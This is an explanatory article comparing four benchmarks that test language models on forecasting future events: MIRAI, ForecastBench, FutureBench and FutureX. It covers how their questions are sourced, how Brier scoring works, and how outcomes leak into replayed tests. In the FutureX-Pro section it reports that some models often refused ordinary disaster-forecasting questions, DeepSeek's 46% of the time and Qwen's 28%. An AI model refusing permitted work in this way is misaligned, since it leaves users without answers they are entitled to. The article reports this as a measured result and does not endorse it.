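# Benchmarks of language models on predicting future events: MIRAI, ForecastBench, FutureBench and FutureX compared

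## What a forecasting benchmark is, and the four compared here

A benchmark in artificial intelligence research is a set of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers, so that researchers can compare different systems on the same tasks. Most benchmarks for language models (programs, such as those behind ChatGPT, that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it) consist of questions with known answers, such as exam problems, facts to look up, or software bugs that somebody has already fixed. A forecasting benchmark consists of questions about events, such as an election or the price of a share, and a system must answer without access to the outcome. A "system" here is whatever is being marked, either a model on its own or a model with its prompts, search engine and other tools.

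*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes statistical forecasting, which extrapolates from long series of numbers, from judgmental forecasting, in which people weigh news, history and rough estimates to put a probability on an event for which no good series may exist. Judgmental forecasting is slow and expensive, so language models, which read quickly and have some knowledge of almost everything, look like candidates for the job. Forecasting benchmarks mostly test judgment, though statistical methods would suit some of their questions just as well, such as tomorrow's temperature or next week's share price.

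Questions about the future also avoid a problem with other benchmarks. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data contain little or nothing. The answers to an older exam may appear in text from before that date, so a high score may reflect memory. Researchers call it leakage when a system learns, by any route, the outcome it is supposed to predict. Together AI's *Back to The Future* (2025), which announced one of the four benchmarks, points out that nobody can train a model on data that do not yet exist. Nobody has to write an answer key either, because the answer is known once the event happens or fails to happen.

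### What a question contains

That last point holds only if the question is precise. Halawi and colleagues give a typical example from April 2023, on whether Starship, SpaceX's large new rocket, would achieve liftoff before 1 May. The question comes with a background note (a frozen valve had just forced SpaceX to call off a launch), opening and closing dates, and a resolution criterion. The answer would be yes only if the rocket left the launchpad intact and under its own power before 11:59 pm Eastern time on 30 April. Without that wording, people could have disagreed about the answer if the rocket had blown up on the pad and thrown its nose cone into the air.

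The question resolved on 20 April, when Starship flew. Resolution is the moment when the outcome is known and scoring can begin, and forecasters also use the word for the outcome itself. The horizon is the time between the forecast and the date in the question. A forecast made on 17 April therefore had a horizon of thirteen days, even though the question resolved after three.

Some systems answer using only what the model learned in training. Others are agents, which first choose their own steps, such as which searches to run or what code to write. Together AI describes an agent, built on Claude 3.7, that had to predict whether annual US inflation would reach 2.6% in June 2025. The agent ran eleven searches, found a rate of 2.4% for May, calculated that the rate would have to increase by 0.2 percentage points in a month, noted that monthly price rises were slowing, and answered no. The answer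 was wrong, as the official figure was 2.7%.

### Scoring a probability

A probabilistic forecast, such as 70%, shows how sure the forecaster is, which a plain "no" does not. The usual way to score one is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The score is (f − o)², where f is the forecast as a number between 0 and 1, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, which serves as the baseline for knowing nothing.

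If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. A forecast of 90% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%. For a forecast f and a true probability p, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when f equals p. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting the probability it believes.

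The second part of the formula, p(1 − p), does not depend on the forecaster. On events with a 70% chance, even a perfect forecaster, who always answers 70%, averages 0.21. Together AI's example of such irreducible uncertainty is whether it will rain at noon on 17 December 2027, which no amount of searching in 2025 would settle. Unlike the top mark on an exam, the best achievable Brier score is therefore unknown, so nobody can tell from a score of 0.15 alone how much room for improvement remains.

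Chance also makes rankings noisy. On any single question of the 70% kind, the exaggerator beats the honest forecaster seven times out of ten, scoring 0.01 against 0.09. The honest forecaster's average advantage is only 0.04, which would take about 84 independent questions to reach twice its standard error (the typical size of the error that luck causes). Real questions are not independent, since one surprise in the news can upset many forecasts at once. Halawi and colleagues warn that their own standard errors are probably too small for a related reason. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026), whose system took part in four weekly rounds of FutureX, another of the four benchmarks, found visible variation from week to week. Each round has different events and a different mix of easy and hard ones.

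FutureX's organisers return results about two weeks after a submission, according to *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026). On ForecastBench, a new system needs 50 days to reach the main leaderboard, and some questions will not resolve until the 2030s. These waits are long in a field where companies release new models every few months.

### The question sets that came first

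The first benchmarks avoided waiting for outcomes by using events that had already happened. For *ForecastQA*, Jin, Khanna and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers write 10,392 questions from 2019 news articles, and let models read only articles from before each question's date. The best model got 60.1% right, about 19 percentage points below human accuracy. In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) considered many of those questions poor, including one about "how many people will the Representative of an internet speak to". They instead built Autocast from 6,707 questions from three public forecasting tournaments and a news archive sorted by date. Their best model got 65% of the yes-or-no questions right, against 92% for the combined forecast of the human participants.

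Such a set works only if the model's knowledge cutoff is before the events. Autocast's test questions resolved between mid-2021 and mid-2022, and Zou and colleagues warned that a model with later training data would no longer be forecasting. In October 2023, *AutoCast++* (2023), a paper on better ways to find relevant news for Autocast's questions, left newer models out of its comparisons because they might have already seen the answers. Autocast could still rank older models, but few people needed such a ranking.

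Halawi and colleagues started again in February 2024 with 914 test questions, all from June 2023 or later. Their system, which searched for news before answering, scored 0.179 against 0.149 for the human crowd. That September, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) observed in *ForecastBench* that the latest models already had training cutoffs later than these questions. They also note that published cutoffs are only estimates, because the later stages of training can add newer facts to a model. Models score better on an expired set, and the scores don't show that it has expired.

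One answer is a live benchmark, which keeps adding new questions and collects forecasts before the events happen. Another is to replay the past more carefully, hiding from the system everything published after a chosen date.

### The four benchmarks

Four projects from 2024 and 2025 approached the problem in quite different ways. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which introduced a fifth benchmark, compares the design of that benchmark, Prophet Arena, with those of the same four.

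The oldest is *MIRAI*, published in July 2024 by Ye, Hu and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the California Institute of Technology. It is a replayed benchmark about relations between countries, based on GDELT, a database that turns the world's news reports into coded events. One of its questions is how Australia will act towards China on 18 November 2023, given information up to 17 November. The answer is a list of codes from a standard catalogue of political actions, such as 036 for expressing an intent to meet or negotiate. The agent read that Australia's leader had visited China and agreed to ease tensions, and it forecast diplomatic cooperation, but the events recorded for that day were disapproval and accusation.

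The Forecasting Research Institute released ForecastBench in September 2024. The economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock both worked on it, as did three of the people behind Halawi's static set. Tetlock is known for his work on superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments. The benchmark is live, and every answer is a probability. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One might be whether the Cavendish, the standard supermarket banana, will fall below half of world banana exports before 2035. Dataset questions are generated from templates and regularly updated figures. One example is whether the average temperature at Abbeville, in northern France, will be higher on a later day than on the day the forecast is due. A system must answer this question for eight later dates, ranging from a week to ten years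 ahead.

Karger and colleagues had funding to run ForecastBench until at least mid-2027, and it was still taking submissions in August 2026. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that quantile questions would follow in the autumn. A forecaster answers these with values for an uncertain quantity instead of the probability of a single event.

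Federico Bianchi, James Zou and five colleagues created FutureBench, which Together AI, a company that provides computing for AI models, announced on 17 July 2025. Its questions come from the news and from the prediction market Polymarket, and the news questions normally resolve within a week. A typical question is whether the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, will cut interest rates by at least a quarter of a point by 1 July 2025. A system picks an outcome, and Together AI's *FutureBench Leaderboard* gives the percentage of correct predictions. The official leaderboard page on the hosting site Hugging Face, Together AI's *FutureBench* (2025), showed only a runtime error in October 2025, so the project seems to have been short-lived.

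FutureX was announced in August 2025, a month after FutureBench, and is a separate project despite the similar name. In *FutureX*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) list FutureBench among the earlier benchmarks and count 42 events in it, compared with roughly 500 a week in their own. They come from ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's owner, and from Fudan, Stanford and Princeton universities. One of their questions is which car will be first in the SUV popularity ranking on 1 September at Dongchedi, a Chinese car review site, and another is the highest price Apple's shares will reach on a given day. Some questions offer options to choose from, while others require a name or a number. The weekly rounds were still running in September 2026, when the system in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* took part in three of them.

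| Benchmark | Makers | First published | Type of event | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAI | University of California, Los Angeles; California Institute of Technology | July 2024 | Actions of one country towards another on a given day | List of event codes |
| ForecastBench | Forecasting Research Institute | September 2024 | Events on prediction markets and forecasting sites; changes in public datasets | Probability |
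| FutureBench | Together AI | July 2025 | Events in the news and on Polymarket | Predicted outcome, such as yes or no |
| FutureX | ByteDance Seed; Fudan, Stanford and Princeton universities | August 2025 | Rankings, prices, official statistics, sport, politics and other public events | Chosen option, or a name or number |

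## Where the questions come from

There is no list of future events to sample at random, so each of the four teams started from sources that produce events or figures at a steady rate, such as newspapers, betting sites or official statistics. They then discarded whatever looked wrong, trivial or impossible to check. The choice of sources and the filtering both affect what a score means. A system may be good at guessing next month's inflation rate and bad at guessing what a foreign ministry will do, so its average score depends on how many questions of each kind the benchmark contains.

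### Questions from the news

For MIRAI, Ye and colleagues took GDELT's coded news events from 1 January to 30 November 2023, kept only those between two countries, and reduced each one to its date, acting country, type of action and target country. For example, the entry (2023-11-03, AUS, 036, CHN) records the announcement that Australia's leader planned to visit China.

The action codes come from CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations), which has 20 broad categories with two-digit codes, divided into subcategories with three-digit codes. For example, category 03, expressing an intent to cooperate, has ten subcategories, including 036, an intent to meet or negotiate. CAMEO also has a finer third level, which Ye and colleagues left out because GDELT's records contain more errors at that level.

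Errors occur at the other levels too, and to guard against them the team requires events to be mentioned repeatedly. The database that agents can search includes only events with at least 50 mentions in a day. Test questions use only events with at least 100 mentions and five articles that the team could download. All the test questions concern November 2023. Many of that month's 152,500 records were repeats, and they described only 7,385 distinct events, of which 2,136 passed the stricter filter. Grouping these by date and pair of countries gave 705 queries, with an average of three correct codes each.

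The filter removes errors, but it also favours events that newspapers report repeatedly, especially public statements by powerful countries. A minister's accusation against a rival power may collect 100 mentions by the evening, while a customs agreement between two small states may never reach that number. Several of CAMEO's categories are also kinds of talk, such as public statements, appeals and consultations, so diplomatic statements make up a large share of MIRAI.

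The team built MIRAI's queries from recorded events, so no query has "nothing" as its correct answer. MIRAI therefore doesn't test whether a model can predict if a country will act at all, which an analyst in a foreign ministry usually has to judge first.

FutureBench also starts from the news, but its questions are about what will happen next. Together AI uses an agent, built on the language model DeepSeek-V3, to read the front pages of a few major news sites, search for background when needed, and write about five questions per session. The agent's instructions call for questions that are meaningful, verifiable and still uncertain at the time of writing.

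Together AI gets only five questions a session from the news, so it adds about eight a week from Polymarket, where people bet money on outcomes. Polymarket has far too many questions about temperatures, share prices and cryptocurrencies, so Together AI removes the general temperature questions and some of the financial ones. Unlike the news questions, the remaining Polymarket questions have no one-week deadline, and some resolve only at the end of the year.

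Questions drawn from front pages mostly follow up on stories that are already big, such as whether the Federal Reserve will cut rates or whether inflation will pass a threshold. They miss developments that editors haven't noticed yet. The choice of questions also depends on what DeepSeek-V3 considers uncertain, and DeepSeek-V3 was one of the models whose forecasts Together AI compared. It's hard to say whether this helped or hurt its results, but ideally the model that writes the questions would not be among those tested.

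### Questions from markets and statistics

Karger and colleagues automated more of the process for ForecastBench. Every day at midnight UTC, a program adds new questions to a bank, updates the outcomes of old ones, and drops those that have resolved or turned out to be invalid. The market questions come from four sites: Polymarket; Manifold, where people bet with play money; Metaculus, where they forecast without betting; and the research institute RAND's Forecasting Initiative. The program gives priority to heavily traded questions, because thinly traded ones tend to be worse. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, then sorts the questions by subject and removes those of low quality.

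The dataset questions come from templates. ACLED, a database of conflicts and protests around the world, records the number of protests in Niger each month, so one template produces the question of whether that number will rise by at least 10% by a certain date. Changing the country or the type of event gives a new question. The four other datasets are FRED (American economic statistics), DBnomics (a collection of public statistics), Yahoo Finance and Wikipedia. Templates produce many questions. When Karger and colleagues described the bank in 2024, it held 6,435 single questions, including 3,220 from ACLED and 18 from the RAND site.

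Karger and colleagues drew roughly equal numbers of questions from each source in this bank and spread them evenly over subjects within each source. A random draw would have made half of ForecastBench's questions about unrest. Every second Sunday they published a set of 1,000 questions, half of which each combined two simpler questions. Splitting the other 500 equally among the nine sources would have required about 55 from each, more than the RAND site had. Because five of the sources were datasets and four were market sites, more of these 500 questions came from datasets.

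The team later changed the proportions. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, described rounds of 500 questions in autumn 2025, with 250 from each type of source. One dataset question from that September was whether the Canadian swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record in the 400-metre individual medley a month later. Another was whether riots in the Philippines would exceed their average over the past year. The market questions in the same round included whether a person would set foot on Mars by 2030, and whether the United States would report 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 2026.

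The sources had not changed by July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute listed the same nine and announced updated dataset questions for the autumn. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found the same even split in August, in an analysis of 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. It also found that half of the market questions had a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1, meaning the crowd was at least 95% sure of the answer. A forecaster who knows the price can do little on such questions except agree with it. Heavy trading may suggest that a question is well written, but it doesn't show that its answer is still uncertain.

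Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by human superforecasters and so has a commercial interest in the matter, raised another complaint in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (April 2026). It argues that dataset questions suit machines because they come with long histories, clear base rates (how often such a thing has happened before) and quick feedback. It describes some market questions, such as those on a commodity's price on a given day, as "dataset questions in market clothing". The Forecasting Research Institute partly agreed in July, writing that models may have an advantage on dataset questions and that market questions are in some ways a better test of human-like skill.

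Good Judgment also points out that developers now know which datasets the questions come from and can practise on them. The same is true of any benchmark built from fixed templates. This need not be cheating, since a system that has learned how often Philippine riots exceed their average does forecast riots better. But the skill may be narrower than general forecasting ability.

### Two thousand websites

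FutureX also uses templates, but takes them from many more places. Zeng and colleagues had an AI agent collect the addresses of 2,008 websites on politics, economics, finance, technology and sport. Two language models removed duplicates and sites that were unsuitable for questions or rarely updated, which left 636. People then reviewed these, looking for reliable, frequently updated sites and especially for ranking lists, and kept 195. These are prediction markets, news sites, entertainment rankings, government sites, and platforms with live financial data.

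For every site that isn't a prediction market, a language model proposes question templates, and the FutureX team checks that a program can retrieve the answer from the page. A person then chooses the best templates. The template for the Chinese car site Dongchedi has blanks for the position, the ranking list and the date. These are filled at random, so one question might be about which car is first in the SUV popularity ranking on one day, and another about which is third in the sales ranking for people carriers on a different day. FutureX draws one question a day from each of 61 daily templates and one a week from each of 71 weekly templates, for a total of 61 × 7 + 71 = 498 questions a week.

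Questions from prediction markets were filtered much more strictly. The markets supplied 487 questions in one week of July 2025. Three language models removed harmful questions and those that depend on personal opinions or private affairs, such as "Will we win 100k tomorrow at the mara hackathon?", which left 193. Zeng and colleagues then removed most of the yes-or-no questions, because random guessing would get half of them right, and only 36 remained. Market questions therefore made up about 7% of that week's candidates, compared with half of a ForecastBench round. Where a market question had several options, a model added unrelated ones to make it harder.

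In the two weeks from 20 July 2025 the benchmark included 1,272 events, which Zeng and colleagues sorted into 11 domains, from politics and sport to health and space. They call the distribution well balanced, but their examples for five of the domains are all numbers or rankings that websites publish on a schedule: the day's ten highest-grossing films on an American box office site, a Chinese index of wholesale grain prices, the market share of Windows 10 according to a Chinese web statistics firm, the "fear and greed" index of a cryptocurrency site, and Dongchedi's five most popular saloon cars. Most of these websites are Chinese or American.

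This follows from the way FutureX collects its answers. A program visits the sites four times each afternoon and evening, Beijing time, and a language model extracts the result. The team drops sites that block such programs and collects more than 97% of the answers without trouble, a good result for several hundred questions a week. With this method, an event that no website tabulates, such as the collapse of a coalition government, can enter only through the few market questions or a news site. Zeng and colleagues removed rankings that hardly ever change, such as the list of the highest-grossing films of all time.

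They also argue that daily changes to the questions keep developers from training on similar ones. That seems too strong, because only the blanks in a template change after the team approves it. A developer who has seen a month of questions knows roughly what to expect the next month.

### Whether the mix matters

Some critics think that many of these questions aren't worth answering. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), who work at the investment firm Bridgewater, complain that ForecastBench includes questions about professional chess players' ratings and that a series of AI tournaments at Metaculus includes questions about podcast rankings. As far as they know, neither topic matters for policy or the economy. They built their own set of 1,610 questions from heavily traded prediction markets and report that it is much harder than ForecastBench.

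One reply is that a question can be a good test without being important. Predicting a chess rating requires finding the current value, seeing how much such ratings usually move and not overreacting to one good tournament, and these skills are useful for other forecasts. This argument holds only if systems that do well on chess ratings also tend to do well on wars and elections. If they don't, the critics are right to care about the mix of questions.

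Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested four models from 2025 on different kinds of question. They began with about 10,000 questions from Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold, covering January to July 2025, after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Many were useless, such as one titled "Daily coinflip" and another about whether its own price would close above 50%. Karkar and Chopra first removed questions with little trading. A language model then sorted the rest into six categories and discarded those that fitted none, leaving about 700. One of the remaining questions was still about whether a certain user would be active on Manifold again before April, so they filtered a second time, leaving 392.

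They drew 150 of these, 25 per category, and gave them to GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models had no search tools and answered yes or no with a confidence between 0 and 1. In a second run, the models also received up to ten news snippets from before the day the question was created. The table shows the average accuracy of the four models.

| Category | Without news | With news |
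|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |

The same four models would look impressive on a benchmark of geopolitical questions and no better than chance on one about finance and sport. Adding news helped in finance and sport and hurt in entertainment and technology, and the average over all six categories fell only from 64% to 62%. Some of the harm came from confusion about what a question referred to. Without the news, one model asked whether applications for MATS would open in March correctly interpreted MATS as an academic programme. With the news snippets, it interpreted MATS as the Mid-America Trucking Show and answered wrongly.

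Each category has 25 questions, so one model's accuracy has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points. Averaging over four models reduces this error less than one might expect, because all four answered the same questions. The 38-point gap between geopolitics and finance is probably real, but the gap between entertainment and sports could easily be luck. The 85% accuracy on geopolitics may not reflect much insight, because questions there are often about whether something dramatic will happen before a deadline, and "no" is usually a safe answer.

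The study's Brier scores are harder to trust. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitical questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. If its probabilities had agreed with its answers, each of its 22 correct answers would have added at most 0.25 to the total and each of its three wrong ones at most 1, so the average would have been at most 0.34. The scoring probably sometimes treated high confidence in "no" as a high probability of "yes", which wouldn't affect the accuracy figures.

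Models have improved a great deal since then, but the issue remains. The blogger Scott Alexander, who discussed it with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. He thinks the next task is to learn how their performance declines on other types, such as the conditional question of how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash.

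### Specialised questions

*FutureX-Pro* (January 2026) extends FutureX, replacing its general coverage with four fields chosen for their practical importance. In finance, it covers 100 American and 50 Chinese companies, with questions such as Tesla's closing price on Christmas Day 2025 or the highest price that China Mobile's shares will reach over five trading days. In retail, it covers 240 products on Temu, a Chinese-owned shopping site, and the system must predict how many units of a product will have sold by a certain hour. Past sales figures are hard to find, so the system receives a copy of the product's page from a week earlier.

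The public health questions come from weekly bulletins of the American and Chinese disease control agencies. One is about the number of positive tests for a particular type of influenza, and another is about the three most common respiratory infections among Chinese children under five. The natural disaster questions also rely on government agencies, and one is about the share of the United States in severe drought. There are 70 templates for health and 92 for disasters, and the blanks in each can be filled with several values.

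Questions about important fields can still be uninformative. On single-day share price questions in October and November 2025, the best system, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, scored 46 out of 100, where an error of 1% earns 80 points and an error of 5% earns none. Share prices move almost at random from day to day, so the sensible forecast is close to the latest price. Much of the remaining error is bad luck, and even a system with sound judgment could score 46. Retail sales were more predictable, and models did substantially better when they also received the sales figure from two weeks earlier, since they could extend the trend.

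Several models often refused to answer the disaster questions. DeepSeek's refused 46% of the time and Qwen's 28%, while GPT-5 refused at most 1%. *FutureX-Pro* attributes this partly to poor searching, arguing that GPT-5's success proves the answers are accessible online. But if an answer was online when the system looked, the question tested search, not prediction. The benchmark's description of one template also suggests this. The question is what likelihood a warning centre in Jakarta will give for tropical cyclones in the next one to three days, and the agent "must locate the specific regional bulletin".

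One of the extensions, FutureX-Search, helps show how much searching matters. It rewrites old FutureX questions in the past tense and lets systems look up outcomes that are already public. On the plainly worded versions, GPT-5.1, again at high reasoning, got 71.8% right, the highest score that *FutureX-Pro* mentions. The set leaves out questions that nearly every model or almost none had predicted correctly, so it is not a representative sample of FutureX. Still, a leading system missed more than a quarter of these answers after the event, so some of the wrong forecasts on the live benchmark are probably failures to find a web page.

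## Live events, replayed events and leaked answers

FutureX-Search deliberately lets systems look up outcomes that are already public. A forecasting test has to prevent this, which is much easier with live events than with replayed ones.

In a live test, the organisers have little to hide from the system, because the news of 17 April does not report what happened on 20 April. To replay the event months later, they have to reconstruct what a forecaster could have read on 17 April, using the present web and present models. The outcome can reach the system through the documents it searches, or through the model itself if its training data extend past the event. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) points out that no test environment can remove what a model learned in training.

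### MIRAI's test month

MIRAI's agents search a fixed database that ends on 30 November 2023, and for each question they see only entries from before the forecast. Ye and colleagues also matched each event's date to the date the news appeared, so that no article could report an event before its recorded date.

Answers in MIRAI could still leak through a model's training data. The queries all concern November 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo, one of the four models that Ye and colleagues compared, has training data up to December 2023. On a subset of 100 queries, it scored 30.0 out of 100 for the detailed event codes. GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a cutoff in September 2021, scored 27.9, and GPT-4o, with a cutoff in October 2023, scored 32.6. The late cutoff therefore gave no visible advantage, perhaps because a model can learn that month's news without learning which codes GDELT assigned to it. Scores varied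 by two to four points between runs, so a small advantage could have gone unnoticed.

All the leading models now have training cutoffs after November 2023, the month MIRAI's questions cover. OpenAI gives April 2026 as the cutoff of GPT-6 Astra, 29 months later, so nobody could tell how much of its score came from memory. Ye and colleagues published a fixed set of questions with no schedule for new rounds. In their conclusion, they plan to add more data sources and models, but not a newer test month. Their method could be applied to later GDELT records, but as published, MIRAI can fairly test only models whose training ended before November 2023.

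### How the live benchmarks collect forecasts

Teams have 24 hours to submit forecasts after ForecastBench releases a question set. FutureBench ran on a weekly schedule, and Together AI waited about a week for the outcomes.

FutureX runs every day. A program selects 70 to 100 events, starts all the systems on a fixed schedule, allows each system at most 30 minutes per question and stores the answers. The events resolve within a week, so a system that makes predictions on 15 July about events between 16 and 22 July gets its full score only after 22 July, when the program has collected the last outcomes from the source websites.

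Zeng and colleagues chose one week as a compromise. A longer window would include more events but delay the results, while next-day questions alone would be few and produce noisier scores. The delay also makes it harder for developers to tune a system through repeated submissions. A system that fails to answer on the day cannot answer later, because some events may have resolved by then and it would have more news to read.

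Of the four benchmarks, only ForecastBench and FutureX were still publishing new rounds in the late summer of 2026.

### Whether a live question can leak

Zeng and colleagues describe FutureX as "contamination-impossible by design" because the answers don't yet exist when the systems make their predictions. This is right for training data, provided the outcome is still open. But people don't always learn the answer on the date given in the question.

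Many quantities build up over time, so part of the total may already be known when the forecast is made. Suppose a question asks whether a country will have more than 50 riots in a 30-day period that ends a week after the forecast. If 46 riots occurred in the first 23 days, about two a day, the system only has to judge whether at least five more will happen in a week that would normally bring about 14. A system that finds the current count will look like an excellent forecaster, mostly because it searched well.

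Charts can cause the same problem. One FutureX question asked which film would be number one on the latest weekly American chart from the website Box Office Mojo on 19 March 2026. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* explains that this chart reflects the previous weekend, and that a headline of 16 March already listed *Hoppers* first for 13 to 15 March. A system answering on 17 March could have looked up the answer.

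Some outcomes become clear months before the official date. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) describe a question they discarded from their replayed benchmark. It asked which country the Pan American Health Organization would review alongside the United States at a meeting about measles on 13 April 2026. Countries in the Americas can lose their measles-free status if local transmission continues for 12 months. The organisation named Mexico in January. GPT-5.5, which had web access, concluded that the answer was already clear on 11 November 2025, because Canada had just lost its status and only the United States and Mexico were approaching the 12-month limit. That may slightly overstate how clear the answer was in November, but by February a model could have found it with a simple search, two months before the meeting.

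Goel and colleagues use this check on all their questions. The model searches the web, answers the question and gives the earliest date on which public evidence settled it. The team replaces the official date with this one and drops questions whose answers were known before the test period. The check depends on hindsight, so the organisers of a live benchmark cannot run it when the questions come out, but they could run it after resolution and leave out every question that was already settled on the day of the forecast.

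When systems have a 24-hour window to answer, one that answers in the last hour may have read nearly a day's more news than one that answers in the first. This advantage is small on ForecastBench, whose dataset questions are about outcomes at least a week away, but it would be large on a question about tomorrow's share price. That is a good reason for FutureX to start all its systems on the same schedule.

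### The same questions before and after the event

Zeng and colleagues measured how much better systems do when the outcome is already available. They took 30 random events from FutureX's two easier levels, where the system chooses from given options, and had systems answer once before the outcome was known and again a week after resolution. The second run tests only whether a system can find and read the answer.

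Zeng and colleagues give the results as a chart without exact scores. Grok-4 did best after the event, followed by OpenAI's models with search and Hunyuan, a model from the Chinese company Tencent. Hunyuan scored much higher after the event than before it, which they take as a sign that it searches well and reasons less well. They also tested SmolAgent, an open-source agent program that can run on different models. It improved markedly after the event with Gemini 2.5 Pro but little with the other models, and some scores fell. A system that does no better once the answer is public probably isn't finding the right pages, which probably weakens its forecasts too.

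With 30 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so small differences in the chart mean little. *Agentic Time Machine*, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reports a larger test of the same kind, in which five models with search tools answered 61 FutureX questions that had resolved between January and April 2026. In one condition the models could use the whole web. In the other, a filter removed pages that gave away the answer or came from after the forecast date. The table shows average scores over three runs on FutureX's 0-to-100 scale, which gives harder questions more weight.

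| Model | Whole web | Filtered web |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 69.1 | 35.0 |
| GLM-5 | 67.5 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.4 | 33.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6 | 27.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.8 | 22.8 |

Each score fell by roughly half when the leaked answers were filtered out. The losses were largest on the hardest level, where systems must give a number or another open answer. GPT-5.4, for example, had to predict the highest price of Apple's shares on 23 January 2026. With access to the whole web, it gave the exact figure, $249.41, in all three runs. With the filter, it answered $250.90, $250.92 and $252.40, which are sensible forecasts based on the previous day's high of $251.

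Even with access to the whole web, no model reached a score of 70. Some pages had disappeared or moved behind paywalls, some searches missed the right page, and sometimes the model found the page but misread or discounted it. A score of 65 in a replay that badly leaks answers can therefore be mistaken for respectable forecasting, because people would expect a system with access to the answers to score higher.

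### The case for replays

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should be cautious about claims that models forecast as well as people. Many kinds of leaks make the results hard to trust, and a good result on a test set may not carry over to real forecasting. Despite these concerns, two of the four people who wrote the paper, Shashwat Goel and Jonas Geiping, later helped build FutureSim, which replays past events.

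Replaying past events lets developers score a system the day after changing it, instead of waiting weeks for new events to resolve. It also lets them test models released months apart on the same questions, which live rounds don't allow because each has its own questions.

Replaying events also makes controlled experiments possible, because the same period can be run again without the news, which a live benchmark can't do. FutureSim takes an agent through the period from 24 December 2025 to 28 March 2026 one day at a time. Each day the agent can search the news up to that date, see which questions have resolved and revise its forecasts for the rest. There are 330 questions, such as who will become prime minister of Nepal, and the agent may name up to five possible answers with probabilities. The best agent, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex program, ended with 24.8% of its top answers correct.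 When Goel and colleagues ran the same three months without any new articles, it got 17.9%. When it considered each question separately, one day before resolution, it got 31.2%. So the daily news helped, but the agent made poor use of it over the long run.

### Rebuilding the web of a past date

An ordinary search engine with a date limit doesn't work well for replays. Goel and colleagues tried this with Brave on a question about the silver medal in the women's downhill at the 2026 Winter Olympics. On the simulated date of 30 January, the agent searched for the favourites. Brave returned a fan-written page dated 9 January that named all three medallists of the race on 8 February, including the silver medallist, Emma Aicher of Germany. Somebody had presumably updated the page after the race, while the search engine kept the old date. Yahoo Finance has the same problem on a larger scale, because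 a share's page keeps its address and old date while new prices appear on it every day.

Even if every page predates the event, the order of the search results can leak the answer. A search in April for candidates to lead Nepal may put articles about the eventual winner, Balendra Shah, at the top because people have read and linked to them since his victory. The agent then sees his name more often than a forecaster in January would have.

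FutureSim's agents search 7.36 million articles from 141 news sources instead of the live web. The non-profit Common Crawl saved these articles at known dates, and the agents cannot open any folder with a later date. The team also chose a model for the search tool that finished training in mid-2025, so that later events could not influence which articles the model treats as similar to a query.

The forecasting company FutureSearch also relies on saved pages for its Bench to the Future series. For the second edition, it wrote 1,417 yes-or-no questions about October to December 2025 and saved the relevant web pages before the outcomes were known. The third, BTF-3, has 1,907 questions, 392 of which have numeric answers, according to the research group Epoch AI. Agents research each question in a frozen copy of part of the internet and get their scores immediately. Wang and colleagues say hindsight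 may still affect the ranking of search results in the second edition, because its search tool takes the order from a live Google search and then drops pages that are not in the saved collection.

Saved collections also limit an agent to what somebody saved, which makes the task less like real research. The sets become outdated too, as MIRAI's did. FutureSearch has published the questions and answers of its second edition online, where the developers of later models may collect them as training data.

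### Filtering the live web

The Agentic Time Machine lets the forecasting agent use the live web through a filter. Whenever the agent searches or opens a page, another language model first reads the result and removes anything that reveals the outcome or is dated after the forecast. To check the filter, the team hand-labelled a sample of 150 search calls and 150 page visits. The filter missed 2 of 26 leaks in the search results and none of 41 among the pages. It also blocked 14 of the 109 harmless pages. Lost evidence therefore explains part of the fall in scores in the table above, though probably a small part.

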